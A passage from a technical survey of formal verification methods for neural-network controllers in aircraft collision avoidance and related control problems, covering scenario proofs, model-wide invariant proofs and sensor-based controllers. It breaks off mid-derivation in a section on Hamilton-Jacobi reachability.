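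The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is sinking towards it, and no alert is in force. The property requires a vertical gap of more than 100 feet at each whole second for the next ten seconds. After "do not descend" or an ordinary climb advisory, the model pilot accelerates at $g/4$, $7g/24$ or $g/3$, where $g$ is 32.2 feet per second squared. After a strengthened climb advisory, the pilot always accelerates at $g/3$.

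Suppose that the gap is 129 feet and that a climb-type advisory comes at once. The height in feet is then:

| Time (s) | Sinking at 22.5 ft/s, response $7g/24$ | Sinking at 22.5 ft/s, response $g/4$ | Sinking at 25.5 ft/s, response $g/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129.0 | 129.0 | 129.0 |
| 1 | 111.2 | 110.5 | 108.9 |
| 2 | 102.8 | 100.1 | 99.5 |
| 3 | 103.8 | 97.7 | 100.8 |

With the response $7g/24$, the gap never falls below about 102 feet, even between whole seconds. With $g/4$ it shrinks to 97.7 feet, so a difference of $g/24$ in the pilot's response is enough to change the result. The tools gave the same results. At 22.5 feet per second, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the property for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, and CORA and CROWN-Reach refuted it for a pilot who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. At 19.5 feet per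 second the property holds for both pilots, and at 25.5 and 28.5 it fails for both. Each result took less than half a second to compute.

The proof at 22.5 feet per second implies that the network calls for a climb immediately from every starting state in the set. If it waited one second before alerting, the middle response would let the gap shrink to about 80 feet.

The refutation at the same sink rate is also partly due to the network. If the network had strengthened its advisory after one second, the pilot would have switched from $g/4$ to $g/3$ and kept the gap just above 100 feet. At 25.5 feet per second, however, the gap falls to 99.5 feet even though the pilot uses $g/3$, the strongest response the model allows, from the start. Descending below the intruder would take the ownship through the forbidden band. No network could satisfy the property, so this refutation shows a fault in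 the scenario and gives no information about the quality of the controller.

The property also tests only vertical distance. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation and still have 15 seconds left when the test ends, so none of the violations is a collision, and the proofs end before a collision could happen.

The proofs also do not cover all the pilot behavior the model allows. The original property lets the pilot choose a different acceleration each second, but the tools tested only two fixed rules for choosing it. A different acceleration leads to a different state, where the network may give a different advisory, so checking the worst immediate choice each time does not necessarily cover every sequence of choices.

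### A stronger or slower pilot

In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer, who designed VerticalCAS, had already analyzed the lead-up to a loss of horizontal separation. They started 40 seconds before the loss, with no alert in force. They allowed any altitude difference up to 3,000 feet and any climb or descent rate up to 2,500 feet per minute, but assumed that the intruder stayed level.

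They divided this space into 3.65 million cells and used Reluplex to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell. This took 32.8 million queries and 175 hours of processor time. Then they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach from each cell in one second, and repeated this step until they had covered the 40 seconds. No reachable cell overlapped the zone within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude. This proves that the system prevents a near mid-air collision if the pilot obeys at once and accelerates within the stated limits.

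The guarantee depends on both conditions. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed accelerations of up to $g/2$, the computed set overlapped the collision zone. Allowing the pilot to pull harder does not necessarily make the aircraft safer, because the wider range of responses also makes its position less predictable.

The proof also failed with a delay of up to three seconds, and in this case the researchers could describe how a collision happens. Suppose the ownship is slightly below the intruder and the system advises a descent. The pilot, still following older instructions, climbs for three seconds and ends up above the intruder. The system then advises a climb, but the pilot has only just begun to descend. This can repeat until the aircraft collide.

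An open-loop check of the networks could not have found this problem. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed it without new networks by adding a rule that stops the system from reversing direction more than once, which made the collision zone unreachable again despite the delay.

### Airplanes, quadrotors and a spacecraft

ARCH-COMP also includes controllers that fly the vehicle directly. Three of the tools produced these results in 2026:

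| Problem | Variables in the state | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 12 | refuted, 7 s | refuted, 6 s | refuted, 2 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | proved, 5 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |

The airplane has to keep its sideways position within one unit of zero, and its roll, pitch and yaw angles within one radian (57 degrees), for two seconds. JuliaReach found a starting state from which the airplane drifts too far sideways within 0.7 seconds. But the model sets the airplane's mass, moments of inertia and gravitational acceleration to 1, and has no separate equations for aerodynamic forces. The starting angles can be as large as one radian, which is the edge of the permitted range. The result is useful as a test of software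 but provides little evidence about real aircraft.

The quadrotor must climb to a height of about 1 meter and stay within 6 centimeters of it, with a time limit of five seconds. Its starting position can vary by 0.4 meters in every direction, and its starting velocity by 0.4 meters per second. CROWN-Reach divided this set into 1,024 parts, while CORA took a hundredth of CROWN-Reach's time. JuliaReach's simulations suggested that the controller works, but the tool could prove the property only after its developers reduced the range of each variable from ±0.4 to ±0.004. Since six variables vary, the smaller set has one trillionth of the volume. A statement that a tool "verified the quadrotor" therefore means little unless it specifies the starting set.

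In the docking problem, the spacecraft's permitted speed depends on its distance from the target:

$$\text{speed} \le 0.2 + 0.002054 \times \text{distance}$$

with speed in meters per second and distance in meters. No tool has yet proved this for the full starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear limit. The starting set leaves little room for error, too. At its nearest and fastest corner, the spacecraft is 99 meters away and moves at 0.396 meters per second, against a limit of 0.403. In CORA's analysis the computed set grew out of control, although simulated paths looked stable. JuliaReach proved the property once its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which lowers the top starting speed to 0.198 meters per second.

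The controllers in the competition are all small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six commands to the plant. Tools that check networks alone can handle far larger ones, but they pass the input set through the network only once. In a closed loop, the set passes through the network and the plant model dozens or hundreds of times. One problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, needs a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in ten seconds. CORA solved it only with the ranges in the starting set shortened to 40 percent of their original length.

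Work outside the competition is similar in scale. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) analyzes a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with two layers of 32 units, over ten steps, or one second of flight.

### The clock inside the model

Most tools in the competition hold each command constant until the network runs again, as in the ACAS Xu loop. The fourth tool, immrax, cannot do this, so its developers assumed that the network updates its command continuously.

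In the single pendulum problem, the verdict depended on whether the controller updated its command continuously or at fixed intervals. The controller must bring a pendulum to within one radian of upright after half a second and keep it between upright and that limit for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it does so with a new command every 0.05 seconds. With continuous control, immrax found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late. The network, the pendulum and the starting set were the same in both cases. Both results can be right, but only the first applies to a controller that runs on a digital computer at that rate.

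For attitude control, the effect of assuming continuous control is unclear because Sasaki and colleagues report the immrax result inconsistently. Their table lists it as a refutation, and their discussion names attitude control as a problem where the assumption changes the outcome. But where they describe the result, they write that immrax verified the property. Until they correct the inconsistency, the result is not evidence either way.

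A similar question arises when a tool replaces continuous motion with discrete steps. The simplest way, forward Euler integration, assumes that speeds stay constant during each step:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + f(x)\,\Delta t$$

Here $f$ gives the rate of change of each variable and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses this version of the competition's problems, including the airplane. A proof of this kind applies to the stepwise equations, and real motion can differ from them. For example, the VerticalCAS equations include the term $a/2$, which makes them exact for constant acceleration. In the case that the tools proved safe, a one-second Euler step would omit this term and put the gap after two seconds at 93 feet instead of 102.8.

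Xie and Alanwar describe how to close this gap. A tool can bound the difference between the stepwise result and the true motion, and add that bound to the computed set at every step. It also needs a separate enclosure for the states between steps. Their own proofs do neither, so they apply only to the discrete model.

### ACAS Xu from a ring and from ten rectangles

The two main closed-loop studies of ACAS Xu used very different starting sets. Clavière and colleagues began when the ownship's sensors first detect the intruder, at an assumed distance of 8,000 feet. The intruder could come from any direction and on any heading that brought it closer. To keep the problem manageable, they fixed the ownship's speed at 700 feet per second and the intruder's at 600, put both aircraft at the same altitude and had the intruder fly straight. The analysis covered 20 seconds.

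The starting positions form a ring around the ownship, and any single box that contains the ring also contains its center, where the aircraft have already collided. The team therefore cut the ring into 629 arcs and the headings into 316 ranges, which gave 198,764 starting cells. When the analysis of a cell was inconclusive, they split that cell into eight and tried again, up to twice.

After about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores, Clavière and colleagues had proved safety for 90.3 percent of the starting states. The share was about 75 percent for intruders approaching from the front left or front right, and between 85 and 100 percent elsewhere. The difficult regions also took at least 50 times as long to analyze. They suggest that these encounters may be the most critical for the controller, but loose bounds could produce the same pattern.

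The method cannot separate the safe states in the remaining 9.7 percent from the unsafe ones. Some are probably safe, but the computed set was too large to prove it. Others are unsafe for any controller in this model, so complete success was impossible, as with VerticalCAS. For example, an intruder that starts exactly head-on closes at 1,300 feet per second. The ownship flies straight for the first second because its first advisory has not yet taken effect. Even if it then makes a strong turn for the rest of the encounter, the aircraft pass within about 485 feet of each other, inside the 500-foot limit.

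Manzanas Lopez and colleagues instead chose ten encounters and surrounded each with a rectangle of possible ownship positions, extending 5,000 feet to either side and 200 feet forwards and backwards. They gave speeds and headings exact values. The intruder started between 43,736 and 120,000 feet away, so the controller had far more time to act. One encounter was head-on. In the other nine, the aircraft flew in roughly the same direction, because flight rules normally put opposing traffic at different altitudes.

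Two tools, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten encounters safe, and the ownship kept well outside the 500-foot limit. When the intruder approached from one side, the ownship turned towards the other. In the head-on case it needed only weak right turns. When it overtook a slower aircraft, it went left or right depending on its exact starting position, so the reachable set split in two.

The average time per encounter was 172 seconds for nnenum and about 39 hours for NNV. Part of the difference arises because nnenum divides a set only when it has to, while NNV divides the starting set in advance. NNV computes reachable sets for the nonlinear equations of motion, while nnenum saves time by using a local linear approximation derived from simulations within each set. The description of this step gives no bound on the approximation's error, so the faster proof provides a weaker guarantee for the nonlinear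 model.

The two tools' built-in simulations did not always agree either. When a faster intruder approached from behind, runs from the same starting points differed by up to about 1,100 feet sideways. The tools had issued different advisories at one step, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest small numerical differences as a cause. Both paths were safe, but near a border between advisories, tiny errors can send the aircraft along different routes.

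Manzanas Lopez and colleagues point out that, for side approaches, they proved their whole region safe using star sets, while Clavière and colleagues proved about 75 percent of theirs safe. This comparison overstates the advantage of star sets because the starting sets differ. An intruder 8,000 feet away can be only six seconds from the ownship, whereas the aircraft in the head-on test start 100 seconds apart.

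Proving that the networks are safe in ten encounters does not prove that they are safe in an eleventh. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) ran the same five networks in random simulations, with a new advisory every second instead of every two. The aircraft started at least 60,760 feet apart, and the intruder flew straight. When position, heading and both speeds varied at random, 8 in a million simulations ended in a collision. In one family of encounters, with the ownship flying at 111 feet per second and the intruder at 1,019, the rate was 2,333 in a million. These figures treat the published rates as percentages, as the column headings label them. A caption calls them collisions per million, which would make most of them fractions of a collision.

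Assuming that the intruder flies straight also makes the result look better. When the intruder held a steady turn instead, collisions in the fully random test rose from 8 in a million to between 411 and 599 in a million, depending on the turn. Sheikhi and Bak also propose tests with position errors of 100 feet, imprecise turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second. In 2023, they judged that a proof for all positions, headings and speeds was beyond the tools of the time, even for an intruder that never turns.

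## Proofs about every state of a model

A model-wide proof covers every encounter that the plant model allows, usually with no time limit. For ACAS Xu, an encounter can begin with the intruder anywhere outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, at any heading and speed. The proof must show that none of these encounters ever leads to a collision. In 2020, Clavière and colleagues wrote that such a proof was still missing for the ACAS Xu networks.

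### Why scenario proofs do not add up

Collecting more scenario proofs rarely produces a proof about every state of the model. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved ten ACAS Xu encounters safe, but each encounter has exact speeds and headings, so no finite number of such proofs covers a range of speeds.

Using ranges instead of exact values closes the gaps, but the number of cells multiplies with every variable. The geometry of an ACAS Xu encounter has five variables, so cutting each into 100 ranges gives $100^5$, or ten billion, cells. Clavière and colleagues needed about 12 days for 198,764 cells with both speeds fixed. At that rate, ten billion cells would take their machine some 1,650 years. In Stony Brook University's *Verifying Neural Networks to Avoid Air-to-Air Collisions*, Stanley Bak, who developed nnenum, calls the ten-encounter study a positive result but also a negative one, because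 it showed how badly the approach scales.

The other obstacle is time, because a proof that covers 20 seconds gives no guarantee for the 21st. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026), a study of a network that doses antibiotics, explains that closed-loop tools cannot produce proofs covering unlimited time because their errors compound from step to step.

The way around this is to find an **invariant set**, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves. Let $X_0$ be the starting states, $E$ the unsafe states and $g(x)$ the state one step after $x$. A set $I$ proves safety for all time if

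$$X_0 \subseteq I, \qquad I \cap E = \emptyset, \qquad x \in I \Rightarrow g(x) \in I$$

The system starts in $I$, each step keeps it there, and $I$ contains no unsafe state. In the earlier altitude example, where the deviation halves at every step, the range from −1 to 1 is invariant. Checking one step therefore proves that the deviation never exceeds 1, whereas repeated interval arithmetic gave an ever wider range. Finding a suitable $I$ for a real controller is the hard part.

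### Forwards over a grid until nothing changes

Julian and Kochenderfer's 40-second analysis of VerticalCAS already covered a whole grid of states. Their 2019 paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, removed the time limit. They again marked the cells that the aircraft could reach, but after each one-second step they also added the cells at the edge of the sensors' view, because a new intruder can appear there at any moment. They continued until the marked set included a collision or stopped changing.

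A set that stops changing is invariant. The set could cycle instead, so it isn't guaranteed to stop changing, but it stopped in all their experiments.

For VerticalCAS with an intruder in level flight, the grid had 653,600 cells. ReluVal, a verifier based on bound propagation, answered 52.5 million queries in 5.5 hours of processor time, much faster than Reluplex in the earlier study. When the aircraft lost horizontal separation, they were at least 390 feet apart vertically. The marked set stopped changing 29 seconds later. The period after horizontal separation is lost matters because an intruder could fly alongside at the same speed, and the vertical gap would then have to last indefinitely.

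The researchers then let the pilot respond less precisely. After an ordinary climb or descent advisory, the model pilot accelerates at 12.2 feet per second squared. With deviations of up to 5 feet per second squared in either direction, the guaranteed gap shrank to 101 feet, one foot above the limit, and with deviations of up to 6 the proof failed. Even the widest successful case limits the acceleration of a pilot with no alert in force to 8 feet per second squared, while the model behind the lookup table allows up to 10.7.

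Turns are harder to verify. HorizontalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu, needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time, even with speeds fixed at 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. The analysis guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet for all time, provided that the ownship turns at exactly the modeled rate and the intruder does not turn. The proof failed when the turn rates were allowed to vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore trained new networks with a lower penalty for alerting. These networks tolerated turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second for both aircraft, but alerted more often.

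Two other tests failed. When both aircraft flew at the same speed, errors in the computed set let the intruder get closer than it really could. When the measured position could be wrong by 5 percent of the distance, many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the computed system could keep reversing direction until the aircraft collided. More generally, Julian and Kochenderfer conclude that the method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder as maneuverable as the ownship, because such an intruder can chase the ownship.

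Smaller cells would reduce the errors, but Julian and Kochenderfer warned in their first study that the number of cells grows very quickly as dimensions are added. Dividing each aircraft's speed into just ten ranges would multiply the number of cells in the HorizontalCAS grid by 100 and increase the processor time to about two and a half years.

### Backwards from the collision

A forward analysis spends most of its effort on encounters that end harmlessly. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from the collisions instead. They examined the full set of 45 ACAS Xu networks, with ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. They made five assumptions, all of which favor the system:

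- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The ownship's speed is constant, and it receives a new advisory every second.
- The ownship turns at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, and flies straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict".
- The sensors are perfect.
- The ownship follows every advisory exactly and at once.

They also added a step to the controller that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network runs. The network then receives only a finite number of different inputs, so the researchers could simply run it on each one instead of bounding its outputs. The size and design of the network hardly matter for this method. It works as follows:

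1. Take a small set of collision states, together with the advisory in force.
2. Compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. For a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear in the positions and velocity components, so one matrix moves the whole set back in time.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in the earlier set, trying each of the five possible previous advisories. Keep only the states in which the network would have issued the advisory from step 1.
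4. Repeat from the states that remain. If one of them lies beyond 60,760 feet, an encounter can begin there and end in a collision. If none remain, these collisions cannot happen.

If every set of collision states eventually becomes empty, the rounded system is safe. If one does not, the researchers replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, the researchers make the grid finer and try again.

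Bak and Tran rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, which divided the collisions into 1,267,200 sets. They did not check every set, because the search usually found a counterexample within a minute. When they replayed these encounters with the original networks, the aircraft also collided.

In one encounter, the network orders a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this. In a more worrying encounter, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system. Average risk figures can hide such cases because they compare total collisions with and without the system.

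A third collision took 159 seconds to develop and involved an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, and its bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause.

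These collisions settle the question for the original networks. No tool can prove them safe over their full range, because they are not safe.

Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses the more surprising ones. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude. Each batch contained 17 collisions on average, or about 11 in a million, close to the 8 in a million that Sheikhi and Bak later reported. Nearly all involved a slow ownship, and the fastest ownship in these collisions flew at 452 feet per second. The backward search found a collision at the same altitude with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, random simulation found about one collision in every 14 batches.

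Because so many collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran next restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe in this range by checking 3.7 million sets in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. They found another collision with the original networks when the ownship's speed was between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

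The successful proof has two gaps. It applies to the rounded controller, and the original could still fail at the same speeds. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second close 2,200 feet between checks, more than twice the 1,000-foot width of the circle that counts as a collision. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

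The backward method is still much faster than the forward grid. It proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds on the same server, with the fixed speeds of the HorizontalCAS study but larger networks.

### Proving a set of actions safe

Both grid methods analyze one particular controller, so a retrained network needs a new analysis. Another approach proves a rule about the aircraft's motion once and then checks each network against the rule. The rule, called a control envelope, defines a set of allowed actions $A(x)$ for every state $x$. Engineers first prove that any controller that always picks an allowed action stays inside an invariant set $I$. They then have to show only that the network $N$ satisfies

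$$x \in I \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) \in A(x)$$

This is an open-loop property. The proof about the envelope already accounts for motion over unlimited time, so a network verifier can do the remaining check without computing reachable sets.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, call their version of this method VerSAILLE and illustrate it with a car that follows another. If the car closes at speed $c$ and can brake at rate $b$, it needs a gap $d$ of at least

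$$d \ge \frac{c^2}{2b}$$

This inequality defines the invariant set. Full braking is always allowed, but holding the current speed is allowed only if the inequality will still be true when the controller next runs. For example, at 20 meters per second with braking of 5 meters per second squared, the car needs 40 meters to stop. If the controller runs every 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks by 2 meters between runs. The network may hold its speed at 43 meters, because 41 meters will remain, but at 41 meters it has to slow down, because otherwise only 39 would remain.

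Teuber and colleagues write the envelope in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that control continuous motion, and check the proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The resulting condition on the network contains squares and products, which ordinary network verifiers cannot handle. Their tool, N³V, replaces these terms with piecewise linear approximations, runs the verifier nnenum on the simplified problem, and then tests every apparent counterexample against the exact terms. This final test makes the method complete for ReLU networks.

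The gain over scenario proofs is large. N³V took 124 seconds to prove that a car-following network with 256 units was safe for a trip of any length, except when the gap was already tiny. The network had been retrained because N³V found unsafe actions for about 3 percent of the original network's inputs. Of four closed-loop tools tried on the original network, only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to cover 0.009 percent of the same states for a tenth of a second of driving.

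For aircraft, Teuber and colleagues took their envelope from an earlier formal study of the original ACAS X tables. They applied it to a set of vertical collision avoidance networks larger than those in Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs, with 270 ReLUs each. The intruder flies level, up to 8,000 feet above or below, and between 6 and 40 seconds remain before a possible collision. The results depend on the previous advisory, which determines the network in use:

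| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with unsafe advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | proved | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | proved | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | violated | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | violated | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | violated | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | violated | 4.89 | 11,323 |
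| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | violated | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | violated | 4.45 | 7,846 |

Many of the published examples are reversals. In one, the ownship has an advisory to climb when the network issues one for a strengthened descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later, even though a safe advisory was available. In another example, the network keeps issuing the strongest descent advisory and the ownship descends into the intruder.

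*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) had already found thousands of unsafe advisories with a simpler form of this check. It used straight borders for each advisory's safe region so that Reluplex could handle them. Straight borders can reveal failures but are not always precise enough for a proof. N³V could prove the "do not climb" network safe only because it tested apparent counterexamples against the exact curve.

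The proofs for these two networks do not show that the whole system is safe. As soon as either network issues a different advisory, another network takes over, and it may be one of the six with violations. The check also skips "clear of conflict", so a network that issues no alert as a collision approaches would pass. Both proved networks also have counterexamples when the intruder climbs or descends.

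These violations are compatible with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VerticalCAS is safe for all time, because the two studies verified different networks and checked different sets of states. Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters from their beginning and checked only the states that the networks' advisories could lead to. Teuber and colleagues checked every state from which a safe response exists, including some that an encounter might never reach. Passing their check is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary. The stricter check is still useful because an intruder that maneuvers unexpectedly can put the aircraft in a state that Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis excluded.

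### Checking only the states that matter

A team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) used similar logic on a controller small enough to check exhaustively. According to *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021), the laboratory had built fallback controllers that take over in an emergency, but these could interfere with the main controller and keep the vehicle from its goal. The team therefore wanted guarantees about the network itself.

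*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues, 2021) reduced the problem to a two-dimensional game. Two aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every step. The intruder tries to hit the ownship, whose maximum acceleration is a third greater. The ownship's network has two hidden layers of 16 units. The team trained it by reinforcement learning to avoid the intruder while changing altitude as little as possible.

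The researchers divided the states by how much the current action matters. In a "safeable" state, the ownship can still escape on the next step whatever it does now. In a critical state, it can escape only if it picks the right action now. In the remaining states, no current action guarantees an escape. A network that acts correctly in every critical state avoids every avoidable collision, so only the critical states need checking.

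This saved a great deal of work, because only 185,000 (0.8 percent) of the 23.2 million small cubes that covered the state space were critical. The solver could prove the network safe in 21,400 of these, and over 90 percent of the others contained a counterexample. Genin and colleagues also found that only 9.9 percent of randomly chosen encounters entered a critical cube. A network can thus look good in random tests even when most of the cubes where its choice decides the outcome contain a counterexample.

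The method may not work on larger networks. Teuber and colleagues tried its approximations and software on the first of their 256-unit car-following networks, and the solver had not finished after 50 hours. The APL controller also outputs a single acceleration, which is simpler than choosing among nine advisories with nine networks.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

An invariant set can have a complicated shape, and a barrier function describes it with a single formula. The function $B$ gives every state a number and has to meet three conditions:

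$$\begin{aligned}
B(x) &\le 0 && \text{for every starting state}\\
B(x) &> 0 && \text{for every unsafe state}\\
B(x) \le 0 &\Rightarrow B(g(x)) \le 0 && \text{for every state}
\end{aligned}$$

The states where $B$ is zero or negative form an invariant set, so the system stays safe for all time. In the altitude example, $B(x) = x^2 - 1$ works if deviations of 2 or more are unsafe. For continuous motion, the last condition is that $B$ must be falling everywhere on the border, where $B = 0$, so that the motion leads back inside.

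A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that a system settles at a target, such as level flight. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path. Since $V$ never rises, if it starts below some value, it stays below that value. A Lyapunov function can therefore also serve as a barrier, as long as all states where $V$ is below that value lie in the region where its conditions hold.

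There is no general method for finding either function, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as $B$ or $V$. A verifier searches for states that break the conditions, and the training program adds them to its examples. This repeats until the verifier finds none. Li and colleagues show that α,β-CROWN can check these conditions because each is an inequality over a box of states. The tool bounds the controller, the plant model and $V$ together as one function. Their example allows a tolerance of one millionth because $V$ cannot decrease any further at the target, so it does not prove that $V$ decreases very close to the target.

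Exact checkers avoid loose bounds by splitting the network into linear pieces. A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so it divides the state space into regions with flat sides. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists all the regions of a ReLU Lyapunov function $V$ and checks each one. Within a region, $V$ is linear and takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners proves that it is positive. Its slope is also constant, so to check that $V$ falls, the tool only has to bound the nonlinear terms in the plant model. In a demonstration with two state variables, a network of eight units had 16 regions, and ten of them violated a condition.

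Hyperlyve lists regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools, and it has proved the stability of systems that the best existing verifiers could not handle. But the number of regions limits any method that lists them. One hidden layer of 100 units can divide a space of two variables into at most 5,051 regions. For five variables the maximum is about 79 million, and for the 12 variables of the airplane in ARCH-COMP it exceeds a quadrillion. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that the checking problem is co-NP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as showing that a 3-SAT formula has no solution.

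Teuber and colleagues found in 2024 that comparable proofs for neural controllers over unlimited time had not gone beyond networks of 30 units, and that for continuous motion, researchers had verified certificates only for linear controllers with a single layer. Hyperlyve now handles functions with several hidden layers, but it requires the closed loop to change smoothly with the state. A controller that jumps between five turn advisories does not meet this requirement. Lyapunov methods are therefore better suited to networks that hold an attitude or an altitude than to networks that choose advisories.

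### Limits set by the plant model

A model-wide proof covers every state of the model, but only for the pilot, intruder and sensor behavior that the model allows. Julian and Kochenderfer explain that this behavior has to be tightly limited because a proof fails if any collision is possible, however improbable, whereas dynamic programming can weight an unlikely pilot response by its probability. If the model lets the pilot ignore every advisory, no controller can be proved safe. Engineers therefore have to exclude from the model some behavior that does occur, and they need other evidence to estimate how often it occurs.

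To avoid this all-or-nothing choice, *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) gives probabilistic guarantees for the VerticalCAS networks. But these guarantees are only as good as the probabilities they assume for each response.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the envelope method to highway driving and represents quantities such as braking power with symbols instead of fixed numbers. One proof therefore covers many vehicles, and reaction time and braking power can vary within bounds during the drive. An engineer who measures a longer reaction time can insert the new value without repeating the proof about the car's motion, but the network still has to satisfy the new condition.

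VerSAILLE also assumes exact arithmetic, but flight computers round numbers. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend the method to finite precision by treating control as a game against an opponent who disturbs the measurements, commands and calculations. A controller that stays safe under every disturbance of a stated size is also safe from rounding errors of that size.

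Engineers can also change the controller to match the proof. Bak and Tran's guarantee would apply directly to flight software that includes their rounding step, and they expect only a small loss of performance. But engineers cannot control the intruder, and Bak and Tran's guarantee for a fast ownship assumes that the intruder never turns. Sheikhi and Bak's simulations showed how important that assumption is.

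## Controllers that depend on sensors and cameras

The proofs described so far assume that the network receives exact positions, headings and speeds. A network that taxis an aircraft by camera receives an array of pixels instead. The requirement to stay on the runway concerns the aircraft's position, and no formula identifies which pixel arrays show a runway from a given position. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, explain that engineers would have to define every image that looks like a runway. The network they study receives only 8 × 16 gray pixels, but with 256 shades per pixel there are $2^{1024}$ possible images, and almost all of them are meaningless noise.

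Setting a range for each input, as is done for ACAS Xu, does not solve this specification problem. Pixel ranges wide enough to cover the runway in both sun and shade also allow countless images that show no runway. Narrow ranges around one photograph cover camera noise but exclude ordinary changes, such as different lighting or a skid mark.

Researchers therefore replace the camera with something simpler: a bound on its error, a network that draws runway images, a table of past mistakes, or the geometry of painted markings. A proof holds only for the system with that replacement.

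### When the size of the error is known

The simplest case is bounded sensor error, where each measured value $\hat{x}_i$ always lies within a known distance $e_i$ of the true value $x_i$:

$$|\hat{x}_i - x_i| \le e_i$$

A proof can then ignore how the sensor works and allow for every measurement within these limits. The taxiing controller in the study by Katz and colleagues shows what this costs. Its network estimates the distance from the centerline $\hat{p}$ in meters and the heading error $\hat{\theta}$ in degrees, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle in degrees:

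$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$$

Suppose the aircraft is 2 meters to one side of the centerline and parallel to it. With perfect measurements, the rule sets a steering angle of −1.48 degrees, which turns the aircraft back toward the centerline. If the measured position can be off by up to 1 meter and the heading by up to 2 degrees, the steering angle can be anywhere from −3.10 to 0.14 degrees, so the proof must allow for a slight turn away from the centerline. If both errors stay at their limits, the aircraft settles about 2.2 meters off center, so no proof that allows for these errors can show that it always stays closer than that.

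A camera's error depends on the scene, so a data sheet can't give its limit. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) takes the limit from test images instead. Its only aviation case is the same taxiing aircraft with the same steering rule, and its other case is a rover.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards in time, like the dynamic programming behind the ACAS X tables, but uses the worst case instead of an average. Let $l(x)$ be the distance to the runway's edge, and let $V(x,t)$ be the smallest such distance between time $t$ and the end of the run if the measurement errors are always as harmful as possible. At the end, $V$ equals $l$. For a short time step $\Delta t$ before that,

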